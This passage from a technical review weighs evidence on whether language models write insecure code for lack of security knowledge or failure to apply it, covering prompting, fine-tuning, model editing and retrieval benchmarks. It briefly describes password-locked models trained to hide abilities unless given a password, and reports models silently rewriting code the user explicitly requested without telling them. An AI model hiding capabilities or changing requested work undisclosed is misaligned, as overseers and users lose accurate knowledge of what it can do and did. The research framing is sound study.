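|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.3% | 30.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.5% | 48.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7% | 57.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.9% | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 89.1% |

The smallest model gained nothing from the reminder and 13 points from BRACE. The two largest models got most of their gain from the reminder, which left them less room to improve further. Still, we would expect this pattern if larger models can usually find the risk once they look for it and smaller ones need it pointed out.

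### Activated or supplied?

Xu and colleagues conclude that BRACE activates knowledge the target model already has. The names-only result supports this conclusion for knowledge of the defence. The name "SQL injection" doesn't include instructions for writing a parameterised query, so that knowledge must come from the model.

But BRACE supplies the diagnosis, and most of the target models couldn't have made it as well themselves. Gemma-4-31B included the correct CWE among its first three predictions on 58% of the CWEval tasks, compared with 33% for Qwen3-8B, 22% for Gemma-3-12B and 9% for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma-3-4B's score was low partly because it gave 35 answers in an unusable format. The diagnosis counts as injected knowledge only if knowing a rule includes knowing when it applies. Small models needed outside help to find the risk but often didn't need to be told how to avoid it.

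The official guidance mattered more for some models than the average suggests. For Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, adding the descriptions and mitigations gained less than one point over the names alone. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the average from 80% to 94%, so that model probably lacked some knowledge of the remedies. Gemma-3-4B gained about 12 points in Java and Python but fell from 87% to 57% in C++, where the longer prompt seems to have confused it.

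The self-audit didn't use a stronger model to help. Each model wrote a draft, diagnosed it and then repaired it in a fresh conversation, and the share rated safe rose from 17.8% to 54.9%. The models got no outside information about the flaws, so the improvement is good evidence that they had knowledge they hadn't applied in their drafts. Comparing the self-audit with BRACE doesn't show how much of BRACE's remaining lead comes from its stronger selector, because the self-audit also lacked the official guidance and started from a finished draft. Using each small model as its own selector would test this more directly, but Xu and colleagues don't report that test.

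Only Gemma-4-31B filled both roles. On CWEval, its joint success rate was 79.0% with the generic reminder and 82.4% with BRACE, a difference of four tasks. On BaxBench, it had one attempt at each server application in Python, JavaScript and Go, with the following results.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 65.9% | 33.8% |
| Generic reminder | 64.6% | 37.3% |
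| BRACE, same model as selector | 62.0% | 42.2% |

When the model first named the risks itself, it wrote 15 more applications that were both secure and working than it did with the reminder, and 12 of those 15 were in Go. No stronger model was involved, which favours the explanation that the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it. However, the risk descriptions and mitigations still came from the catalogue.

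### Hints that models write for themselves

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* tested eight older models without giving them a catalogue of weaknesses. Each model listed five weaknesses that a task was likely to trigger, then wrote the code with that list in the prompt. In two further conditions, the researchers gave the model the name of the weakness being tested for, either alone or with GPT-4o's explanation of how it could arise in that task and how to avoid it. CodeQL checked each program for that weakness. The study didn't test whether the programs worked.

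These are the shares of programs with the target weakness on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks:

| Model | No hint | Own hints | Correct name | Name and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0% | 15.7% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 12.4% | 22.3% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 22.3% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

GPT-4o's own hints gave it most of the benefit of being told the name of the weakness. On the larger SecCodePLT benchmark, they lowered its rate of insecure code from 15.0% to 2.6%, compared with 1.2% when it was given the correct name. It evidently had the knowledge to recognize and avoid most of these weaknesses but didn't apply it when given an ordinary request. Ilya Kabanov's agents also wrote safer code after writing their own threat models.

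CodeLlama-7B's results are much stronger evidence of missing knowledge. Neither the name nor the explanation made any difference on SecurityEval, so recognition wasn't its only problem. It may not have known how to write the defences, though a model that follows instructions poorly would give the same result.

Wrong hints can make code less secure. GPT-3.5-turbo's lists missed the target weakness in 70 SecurityEval tasks, and its vulnerability rate on those tasks rose from 4.3% to 22.9%. On SecCodePLT, GPT-4o's rate fell from 17.6% to 8.2% even on tasks where its list missed the target, so part of the benefit came from a general focus on security. When the list included the target, the rate fell from 14.0% to 0.4%.

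Averaged over all eight models, the benefit was small, between 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points depending on the benchmark. The share of SecurityEval programs with any weakness rose by an average of about 1.2 points. The paper gives this average as 9.4 points, which is actually the sum of the eight changes.

### Repair with different feedback

The same study tested what models do after CodeQL finds a flaw. The models received CodeQL's short message, an explanation of it by GPT-4o, or an explanation they had written themselves.

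In one task, a program had to unpack an archive into a folder, and CodeQL warned that users could influence the file paths. The model tidied each path and removed the slash at its start, but an attacker could still use `../` to place files outside the folder. When given GPT-4o's explanation of the attack, the model added a check that every file would end up inside the folder, which fixed the flaw. The first repair is an implementation failure, and the model seems to have failed because it didn't understand the attack.

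Llama-3.1-8B also needed outside help, because it could use a correct explanation of a flaw but couldn't reliably produce one. On SecurityEval, CodeQL's message lowered the model's target-weakness rate from 24.0% to 19.0%, and GPT-4o's explanation lowered it to 15.7%. When the model used its own explanation, the rate rose to 27.1%.

The teacher in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* was GPT-4o, so giving GPT-4o the teacher's explanations was really the same as giving it its own. The paper presents the equally good repairs in these two conditions as evidence that GPT-4o can act as its own explainer. A better comparison is between an explanation and CodeQL's raw message. The raw message reduced GPT-4o's rate on SecurityEval from 25.6% to 11.3%, and an explanation reduced it to 9.9%, so the explanation added little.

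On CyberSecEval, a benchmark built from real projects, GPT-4o's explanations helped less on average than CodeQL's raw messages. The tasks often trigger several flaws at once, and the researchers suggest that weaker models carried out only part of the longer instructions. CodeQL both supplied the feedback and scored the repairs in all these tests, so some repairs may have passed its checks without preventing an attack.

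### Commercial models in August 2026

Xu and colleagues also ran their CyberNative test on six commercial models, with optional reasoning turned off. The table averages the three languages.

| Model | No mention | Generic reminder | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.9% | 83.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.4% | 71.1% | 90.6% |
| Average of all six | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |

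The generic reminder produced 85% of the total gain for these models, compared with about 22% for the four small open ones. A reminder doesn't tell a model which flaw to avoid, so the commercial models must already have been able to identify and prevent most of these flaws. The remaining 11 points are consistent with the models failing to recognize a flaw, though the official guidance may also have included some fixes they didn't know.

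The first column makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary requests. Rahman and colleagues found only 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs insecure on other tasks. The CyberNative test includes requests for unsafe functions, and it counts refusals and invalid answers as unsafe. When Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, gave GPT-4o 424 Python tasks from the same dataset with a minimal prompt, 338 of its answers were refusals or otherwise not valid code. A prompt that required code in a fixed format reduced this to between 37 and 52, depending on the version. Xu and colleagues don't report how many such answers their models gave, so the reminder may have improved some scores by producing a usable answer.

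### Why CIPHER found so little improvement

Security prompts had far less effect on cryptographic code. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, wrote 150 Python tasks in three versions: with misleading advice, without security guidance and with explicit security requirements. Seven models answered each version five times, and GPT-4o checked the programs for 58 types of flaw. At least one flaw appeared in 76.9% of programs with misleading advice, 74.2% without guidance and 71.7% with the security requirements.

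The secure prompts went beyond a generic reminder and included remedies, such as using a fresh random value for each encryption and avoiding MD5 and SHA-1. Even these instructions barely helped, which at first sight looks like strong evidence against BRACE's conclusion.

Much of the contrast probably comes from how the benchmarks define success. CIPHER counts a program as vulnerable if it has any of 58 flaws, while the prompt usually addresses only one. Suppose 70% of programs contain a flaw the prompt doesn't mention and 14%, independently, contain the flaw it does mention. About 74% then contain at least one, and eliminating the mentioned flaw would lower this only to 70%. Manolov and colleagues report that secure prompts often discouraged the targeted flaw while others remained. CWEval, by contrast, tests for the weakness each task was designed around, which is the same weakness BRACE's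 selector is meant to identify.

The judge may also have kept the rate high. About a quarter of the flaws it reported were "no authentication", meaning that the program encrypts a message without a way to detect tampering. The judge was given only the code and was told to flag missing authentication, so it couldn't check whether another part of the system was supposed to provide it. In a human check of 210 programs, the judge was about 86% accurate.

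Longer programs also give the judge more to flag, which might explain some unexpected results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest vulnerability rate (89.1%), and the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the lowest (56.0%). GPT-5.1 Codex had a lower rate with misleading advice (65.3%) than with security requirements (73.7%). The version without guidance still requested "production-ready" code, which may have encouraged some defences and narrowed the difference.

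Manolov and colleagues suggest that models satisfy the constraints stated in a prompt without enforcing security across the whole program. BRACE's results are compatible with this, since the models it tested did well when someone had chosen the right risk to mention. CIPHER can't show whether the models knew how to prevent the other flaws, because its prompts didn't name them.

A test by the security consultancy IOActive also found little benefit. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) tested nine models with six levels of help. The average security score was 57.0% without help, 55.2% with "write secure code", 56.0% with a brief mention of the threat and 58.5% with examples of secure and insecure code. The plain instruction raised the scores of both Claude models but lowered those of the other seven. This is weak evidence that most models lack the knowledge, because the scores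 come from automatic pattern detectors and the report gives Python's vulnerability rate as 43.4% in one place and 60.5% in another.

Most other work favours specific prompts. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a consensus that prompts naming the CWE outperform generic ones. The reductions it reports range from up to 56% with a security-minded persona to 94.5% with a prompt that combines remedies for the weakness with general and language-specific rules. These figures come from different studies and models, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of the extra detail.

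### Safer code that does something else

A security prompt can also make code safer by changing what the program does. Urmi and colleagues found that stricter prompts led models to remove or rewrite unsafe constructs that the user had explicitly requested, without telling the user. Users would usually want `strcpy` replaced, but a safer substitute can break compatibility, as it did when Codex-Mini changed the encryption mode that a task required.

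Such rewriting can also make the measurements harder to interpret. As the prompts became stricter, the rate of high-severity findings in GPT-4o's code fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while the rate of low-severity findings rose from 32% to 43.5%. Urmi and colleagues interpret this as a redistribution of risk. Part of the shift may be real improvement, because Bandit, one of their two analysers, gives low-severity warnings even for some of the safer ways to run a system command.

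*Poster* (2026) reports that security prompts lowered vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%, depending on the model, but worked least well when an explicit functional requirement conflicted with secure practice. Regressions in those cases reached 19%. *SecPI* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in training, with a small drop in functional correctness after models were fine-tuned on security reasoning.

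Security prompts don't always make code less correct, though. In *CodeAssay* (2026), a security-focused prompt made no statistically significant difference to correctness for any of seven models on 185 tasks, and no model's score changed by more than 2.7 points. BRACE also left average performance on HumanEval almost unchanged, at 79.9% compared with 79.7%. But most HumanEval tasks are small puzzles with nothing to secure, so there is little reason to change the program.

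In late 2026, Andročec had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 build 100 web applications, each with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements (*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*). The first application, which is almost identical to `greet`, asks for a visitor's name in a form and then greets the visitor. The paragraph requires output encoding against cross-site scripting, which this application needs. It also requires password hashing, secure session cookies and access control, although the application has no accounts.

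Across all the applications, the security paragraph reduced the number of scanner findings by about a third, equally for both tools. High-severity findings in the code that the agents wrote fell by nearly half. Andročec didn't confirm that any of the findings were exploitable. Because the paragraph states the remedies, the improvement can't show whether the agents already knew them. The agents also followed the parts that didn't apply, often adding login and session code to applications without users. The number of outside packages that the applications declared roughly doubled, so those built with the paragraph had more high-severity warnings about vulnerable packages than those built without it.

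## What fine-tuning for security adds

A security prompt has to accompany every request. Fine-tuning instead changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so a developer who asks for `greet` can get safe code without mentioning security.

Fine-tuning examples can teach the model something new, such as the fact that browsers run markup hidden in a name, or they can make it apply knowledge it already had by default. A higher security score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

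### Three tests of what the training did

One test of whether a model already knew how to write secure code is how few fine-tuning examples it needs. Other things being equal, a behaviour that the model already shows occasionally should take less training to bring out. In the toy model of pretraining, the escaped greeting had a probability of 30%, and fine-tuning has to raise the log-odds by 3.8 to bring this to 95%. A model that had hardly ever seen escaping might give the escaped greeting a probability of 0.01%, and fine-tuning would have to raise the log-odds by 12.2 to reach the same level.

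Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew which abilities were hidden. Then they fine-tuned it on good answers to prompts without the password. A few high-quality examples were often enough to restore the full ability, and training on one kind of task could also restore abilities in others.

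The result applies only partly to security, because the lock came from fine-tuning and may be easier to undo than a habit from pretraining. Many security rules are also short enough that a model could learn one, such as "escape the visitor's name", from a handful of examples even if it were new to the model. Improvement after training on a small set is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the model already knew the rule.

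Testing the model on weaknesses absent from the training data is more informative. If a model trained only on memory errors starts escaping user-supplied names, the training examples are unlikely to have taught it to do so. The tested weaknesses have to differ enough from those in training, though. SQL injection and cross-site scripting have different CWE numbers, but both come from trusting outside text.

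Researchers can also train a model on material without any security content. If its code still becomes safer, new security facts can't be the reason. The result is weaker evidence that the model began applying security knowledge it already had, because the training may have made it a better programmer in general.

### SVEN, SafeCoder and the value of bad examples

He and Vechev introduced one of the first methods, SVEN, in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023). It learns from pairs of real functions, each showing the code before and after a security fix. Later researchers use a version of the dataset with 710 pairs covering nine weaknesses. SVEN learns a prefix, a set of vectors that each layer treats as if they came before the text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to Lee and colleagues, its training objective combines ordinary code prediction with terms that reward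 the secure version and penalise the insecure one.

SafeCoder, the method from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, changes the weights themselves and mixes security fixes with ordinary instruction tuning. Where the fix changed the code, it adds up two losses:

loss = −log *p*(safe token) − log(1 − *p*(unsafe token))

In `greet`, the safe token after `"<h1>Hello, " +` is `escape` and the unsafe one is `name`. The second term is 1.2 if the model gives `name` a probability of 70%, and 0.05 if it gives it 5%. Both methods assume that the model has learned insecure patterns and needs to be trained away from them. KAUGE found that SafeCoder's quiz scores stayed within a point of the original model's, which is consistent with this training adding little knowledge.

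*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the penalty matters. Fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B on secure code alone raised the share of its programs that passed CodeQL on SecurityEval only from 55.0% to 57.0%, while SafeCoder, which includes the penalty, reached 73.7%. If the model's problem were that it had seen too little secure code, the secure examples should have helped more.

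Their own method, Tree-like Self-Play, trains a model against its own continuations. Another language model marks the places in a secure function where a programmer could easily have introduced a flaw. At each of them, the model being trained writes its own continuation, and training makes the secure original more probable relative to it:

loss = log(1 + e^−(*f*(original) − *f*(own version)))

Here *f* is a scaled log-ratio that measures how much more probable a program has become since the last round of training. The method treats the model's own version as the worse one without checking whether it is insecure. The trained model still scored 75.8% on SecurityEval, although nobody tested whether the programs it wrote there worked.

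Chen and colleagues also trained models on C and C++ code covering 110 CWEs and tested them on 40 others. The table shows how many vulnerabilities a language model found in the generated programs.

| Model | Before | Secure examples only | Trained against own versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 32 |

Training on secure examples alone made both Qwen models worse on unfamiliar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models memorising fixes. Alternatively, the models may have started to write fuller programs, which gave the judge more to flag. That would fit the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on HumanEval, which rose from 52% to 73% at the same time. Training against the model's own versions helped all three models on unfamiliar weaknesses, but the Qwen models improved by only four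 or five vulnerabilities.

### How SecPI trains a model to look for risks

*SecPI*, which a team from Berkeley and ETH Zurich published in April 2026, teaches a reasoning model to think about security when it gets an ordinary request. The researchers took a tenth of KodCode, a collection of 487,000 Python problems that wasn't made for security. A small OpenAI model then picked out the 1,327 problems whose solutions could plausibly contain a security weakness.

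The researchers then prompted DeepSeek-R1 to identify the CWEs that could arise in each problem and write working code that contained none of them. The prompt didn't say which CWEs were relevant. Finally, they fine-tuned the target model on R1's reasoning and code, paired with the problem alone, so that it learned to produce this kind of reasoning without a security prompt. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole process cost less than $100.

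One of the paper's examples closely resembles `greet`, a function that builds a welcome message for a web page. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, inserted the name unchanged. When reminded to write secure code, it removed spaces around the name, which doesn't prevent an attack. After the training, given a C version of the task, it first calculated how much memory the message needed. It then reread the description, identified that a browser would display the result, and escaped all five special HTML characters.

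These are the results for QwQ on CWEval. The first column follows from the other two.

| Training and prompt | Working | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain request | 84% | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Untrained, generic reminder | 82% | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Untrained, three-step security prompt | 78% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Trained on its own reasoning, plain request | 76% | 56.8% | 74.9% |
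| Trained on R1's reasoning, plain request | 71% | 62.2% | 87.5% |

Training on R1's reasoning raised the joint rate by 14 points, but it also broke many programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unrelated to security, QwQ's pass rate fell from 59.4% to 52.6%. The 30-point rise in the conditional rate therefore overstates the benefit.

The three-step prompt in the third row contains no facts about any weakness, yet it gave the untrained model 12.5 points of the 14-point improvement. QwQ therefore already had the knowledge for nearly all of that improvement, and fine-tuning mostly removed the need to prompt for it.

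The results look less clear-cut for the other three models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gained 5.9 points from the three-step prompt and 8.4 from fine-tuning. The 14-billion Qwen model gained 3.3 points from the prompt and 7.5 from fine-tuning, and the 32-billion Qwen model gained 1.2 and 7.2. In the two Qwen models, R1's examples produced improvements that a request for careful reasoning didn't.

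### What came from the teacher

R1 is a stronger model than its students, so they may have learned new facts from its reasoning. To check this, the researchers also had QwQ solve the 1,327 problems under the three-step prompt and then trained it on its own reasoning. The joint rate rose by 8.6 points, about three-fifths of the gain with R1 as the teacher. The only outside help was the choice of problems and the wording of the prompt, so this smaller gain is good evidence that training drew out knowledge QwQ already had.

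The other 5.4 points could come from knowledge that R1 supplied or from R1's better habits, and the table can't distinguish between the two. A more thorough search for risks would help even a student that already knew every defence.

Its own reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's joint rate by only 0.7 points. The model wrote safer code, with its conditional rate rising from 63.4% to 78.6%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from about 74% to 61%. It seems to have had enough knowledge to add defences, but not enough to keep the programs working when it did. Reasoning from QwQ raised its joint rate by 7.4 points, about as much as reasoning from R1, so the model evidently needed a better teacher than itself, but not the best one.

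One teacher prompt named the correct CWEs for each task. When given directly to the untrained model, it worked better than any other prompt. But when a teacher wrote its reasoning under this prompt, students trained on that reasoning did much worse than those in the main experiment. The teacher had treated the named weaknesses as requirements and hadn't explained how to find them. If the students had mainly lacked remedies, these examples should have been at least as useful as those in the main experiment. The students needed practice at working out which risks a task involves, which points to recognition failure.

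The trained model's reasoning is consistent with this. With a plain request, QwQ's reasoning included a matching keyword for 14.5% of the weaknesses being tested. The three-step prompt raised this to 39.5%, and training raised it to 51.8%. Keywords are a crude measure, and even after training the model often gave no sign that it had found the right risk.

### SecPI and the three tests

Training on a random third of the set, about 437 problems, produced almost 10 points of the 14-point gain. The full set covers about 100 CWEs, and each problem mentions 1.4 on average, so that third has about six examples per weakness. Six examples could teach a short rule, but that is not many for learning how to apply it in several languages. All the training problems were in Python, but QwQ's joint rate also rose by 14 points on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go.

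To test transfer between weaknesses, the researchers trained QwQ only on injection problems and tested it on memory safety, then did the reverse. The published table gives joint rates higher than the conditional rates, which is impossible. The two sets of percentages were probably swapped, while the gains beside them are in the right place. If so, nearly 90% of the programs worked before training, close to the figure in the main results, and the gains roughly agree with the abstract.

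| Trained on | Tested on | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 42% → 51% | 47% → 73% |
| Memory safety | Injection | 44% → 69% | 50% → 89% |

The gain on memory safety is 8.9 points in the table and 9.9 in the abstract. The gain on injection is much larger and hard to explain by new knowledge. The memory-safety group includes weaknesses that Python programs can have, such as using too much memory, as well as buffer overflows, which are rare in Python. A model can learn little from such problems about escaping a name or separating data from a database query.

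The researchers sorted the problems by weakness, but some information may still leak between categories because R1's reasoning also lists weaknesses that it considers and rejects. A solution to a memory problem may therefore mention SQL injection. This could prompt a student model to check for injection, but it would hardly teach the defence.

For the last test, the researchers used KodCode problems that the filter had classified as irrelevant to security. The joint rate still rose by 7.6 points, more than half of the full gain. However, R1 had solved these problems under the same security prompt, so its reasoning still discussed possible weaknesses. The filter had also been instructed to be conservative, and some of the problems it rejected may have involved real risks. The result shows that the problems don't have to contain a vulnerability, but not that the security reasoning is unnecessary.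 Testing that would require training on solutions R1 wrote without the security prompt.

Fine-tuning on competition puzzles from LiveCodeBench, solved under the same prompt, lowered the joint rate by 2.3 points. These puzzles rarely involve files, users or outside libraries, so a teacher model looking for weaknesses in them probably had to invent some. Training a model to find risks seems to help only when the training code is realistic enough to contain them.

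### SecureVibe on real repositories

CWEval's tasks are single functions. *SecureVibe*, published in September 2026, fine-tunes an agent to work on whole projects. Qwen 3.5 35B had planned and tested for hidden security requirements less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the training focuses on those two steps.

The main training set has 1,648 examples, most of them records of an agent building a feature. It includes 95 in which the agent works out a task's unstated security requirements before coding, and 110 in which it writes tests that distinguish a vulnerable version from a secure one. A comparison set of similar size contained only coding examples. On 420 held-out web-development tasks, the joint rate was 18.5% before training, 24.1% after training on the comparison set and 32.2% after training on the main set. The roughly 200 planning and testing examples therefore made a considerable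 difference, but they came from stronger models, and the testing examples described the vulnerability.

The researchers then continued training in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a program that passed both the functional and the security tests, and 0.5 for one that passed only the functional tests. Unlike a purely functional reward, this favors the escaped `greet`. It works only if the model sometimes writes the secure version, because otherwise it never receives the higher reward.

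The other way used the same model as teacher and student, but gave only the teacher a hint describing the weakness. The student wrote a program from the ordinary request, and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's, so it learned to behave as if it had read the hint. Because teacher and student shared the same weights, anything the teacher added must have come from the hint or from the model itself.

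To test transfer, the researchers picked out tasks whose CWE numbers didn't appear in the training data. These are the numbers of programs that the published percentages correspond to:

| | Before | First stage | With rewards | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, working (of 78) | 16 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| SusVibes, working and secure | 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| BaxBench, working (of 140) | 44 | 47 | 55 | 56 |
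| BaxBench, working and secure | 15 | 19 | 25 | 19 |

The best result on SusVibes, a rise from 6 to 15 secure programs, is statistically significant. But the number of working programs also nearly doubled, to 30. If the share of working programs that were secure had stayed at 38%, about 11 of the 30 would have been secure, so more than half of the gain came from better programming in general. On BaxBench, training with hints left this share at 34%, while training with rewards raised it to 45%.

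"Unseen" is also defined more loosely here than in the SecPI experiment. A weakness counts as unseen if its exact CWE number is missing from the training data, even if a closely related weakness is included. One of the three unseen weaknesses on BaxBench is the upload of dangerous files (CWE-434), and the researchers attribute the hint-trained model's improvement on it to its similarity to path traversal, which the training data covered. SecureVibe gives good evidence that training improves security on unfamiliar tasks, but SecPI's transfer from memory safety to injection is much stronger evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

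### Editing a few parameters

Model editing changes a small part of a network to correct a particular behaviour, and is usually much faster than ordinary fine-tuning. Of the fine-tuning methods, it comes closest to being based on the idea that models write insecure code because they lack knowledge. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it as injecting security knowledge into the model in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*.

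One study turned each of SVEN's 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code into an edit that changes the model so that it continues the code just before the flaw with the first 50 tokens of the fixed version. The study applied three editing methods to six open models and used CodeQL to test the results on the nine weaknesses in the data and 17 others. DINM had the largest gains on the nine, raising the share of secure programs by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 on the other 17. Another method, DEFER*, made the models slightly worse on average on both sets.

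UltraEdit, which takes a minute or two to calculate its change to a late layer, seems to transfer better, gaining 4.5 points on familiar weaknesses and 3.5 on unfamiliar ones. The results for individual models suggest a less favorable explanation for this pattern. All figures are averages over three temperatures.

| Model | Secure, unfamiliar weaknesses | HumanEval pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 49.8% → 65.3% | 16.9% → 7.2% |
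| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 57.4% → 65.0% | 43.1% → 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% → 53.7% | 35.6% → 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.3% → 48.8% | 25.8% → 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.6% → 58.0% | 81.4% → 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 61.2% → 60.1% | 57.0% → 57.4% |

The edits improved security on weaknesses they didn't cover only in the two models whose programming ability they badly damaged. CodeQL checked the programs that compiled for flaws, but nobody tested whether those programs worked correctly. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from code that is safe because it does less. In the other four models, the edits neither harmed programming ability nor improved security on other weaknesses, as one would expect if they had taught the model nine specific corrections.

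To repair the damage, Sun and colleagues developed SafeEdit. After UltraEdit, it trains the whole model on general coding instructions, with a penalty for moving the edited parameters:

loss = ordinary loss + μ‖θ − θ_edited‖²

Here θ is the current value of the parameters that UltraEdit changed, θ_edited is their value just after the edit, and μ is the strength of the penalty. This second stage isn't meant to teach security, so it comes closer to training without security content than SecPI's experiment does. On unfamiliar weaknesses, it raised the share of secure programs from 48.8% to 54.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 53.7% to 54.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that also tests function, the joint rate averaged over eight models rose from 44.3% before any changes to 50.3% after both stages.

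General training improved the smaller Llama model's handling of unfamiliar weaknesses more than training on 710 security edits had. New security facts are unlikely to have caused this improvement. The model may have become better at using what it already knew, or just better at programming, since its HumanEval score also rose.

### Flaws that resist tuning

Fine-tuning works far better on some weaknesses than on others. Lee and colleagues compared seven methods that train only a small number of parameters, often well under 1% of the model. The best known, LoRA, leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

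*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, and *B* and *A* are eight wide, then *B* and *A* together have about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Prompt tuning trains even fewer numbers. It learns a few vectors that the model processes like extra words at the start of the prompt.

Of the methods trained on about 140,000 secure Python files, prompt tuning did best. For CodeGen2 16B, it raised the share of outputs that compiled and passed static analysis from 67.3% to 80.9%. About half of this gain came from more programs compiling. Among those that compiled, the share that passed static analysis rose from 77.5% to 84.7%. Prompt tuning learns only a few vectors and leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged, so its advantage over LoRA fits the explanation that models have security knowledge but don't apply it. But prompt tuning didn't clearly improve the models'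 default output. At temperature 0, it lowered the score for six of the eight models and raised it for only one. The gains appeared at higher temperatures.

The most effective methods reduced command injection and SQL injection by about 92%, but path traversal and hard-coded passwords hardly changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the injection flaws have a recognisable form, whereas the other two depend on what the program is for. A model surely knows that passwords don't belong in source code. But if a short prompt calls for a password check without specifying where the correct password is stored, the model has to invent a source, and the easiest option is to write the password into the code. More examples of secure code wouldn't supply the missing location.

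Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in C in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*. They repaired programs automatically and trained StarCoder2-7B on 33,975 of them. In the programs the model wrote when tested, buffer overflows fell from 17 to 1, but unchecked return values rose from 5 to 6. More programs compiled after the training, so the rate of unchecked values fell slightly, from about 14 to 11 per 100 compiled programs. Unchecked return values had made up more than half of all the flaws in the programs before repair, and the repairs removed 98% of them, so if training worked mainly by supplying examples of a defence, this weakness should have improved more than the others.

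In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) trained models on secure solutions to the same ten scenarios they used for testing. The experiment therefore can't show whether fine-tuning transfers to new scenarios, but it should have been the easiest possible case for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning eliminated SQL injection, as did every prompting method. Poor input validation and missing rate limits persisted, though none of the ten scenarios was designed around either weakness. Attempts to fix other flaws often introduced new validation errors.

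Training can help with path traversal, however. Before SecPI's training, QwQ didn't mention the risk in its reasoning when it wrote a C function that reads a file from a given folder. After the training, its function rejected file names containing slashes, worked out the real location of both the folder and the file, and checked that the file's path began with the folder's. The training fixed QwQ's failure to recognize the risk, but the new check has a much less serious implementation flaw. If the folder is `/data/files`, a link inside it to a file in `/data/files-private` passes, because that file's path begins with the same characters.

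## What retrieved security knowledge adds

Retrieval adds relevant text to the prompt without changing the model's weights, so a new security rule can affect generated code the same day someone adds it to the retrieval database. Researchers usually use retrieval to supply knowledge the model is missing, but a retrieved paragraph about escaping can also help a model apply a rule it learned in training. Safer code after retrieval therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was missing.

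### From a stored fix to a prompt

The first step is to build a store. The raw material is usually pairs of functions from public projects, before and after a security fix, which a language model may summarise as rules. An entry that would help with `greet` could look like this:

```text
Rule: Escape text from users before inserting it into HTML.
Example: page = "<p>" + escape(comment) + "</p>"
```

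When a request arrives, a retriever scores each entry against it. A sparse retriever such as BM25 counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the request and the entry into vectors *q* and *d*, and computes their cosine similarity:

similarity = *q*·*d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The system then puts the best few entries in the prompt along with the request, and the model writes the program as usual.

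Matching a request to the right entry is the hard part. The request for a greeting mentions a name and a heading, while the entry above is about comments. A retriever that compares only what programs do might return another greeting function with no security lesson. Some systems therefore use a language model to guess the risk first, then search for entries about it. Some of their benefit may come from the guess, as it did in BRACE.

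### Telling knowledge from a reminder

Comparing relevant entries with irrelevant security text is one way to test whether retrieval does more than remind the model about security. If both help equally, the text is only a reminder. If only the relevant text helps, it may have supplied a missing fact or pointed the model to knowledge it already had. Xu and colleagues found that random CWEs helped far less than predicted ones, but that the CWE names alone gave most of the gain.

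Comparing rules with code examples tests whether a model already knows how to write the defence. If it does, it should need only the rule. However, a model can also copy example code without learning anything from it.

The most decisive test uses facts the model can't have learned in training, such as a company's own function for cleaning names. If the model calls that function, it must have learned of it from the prompt.

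### RESCUE

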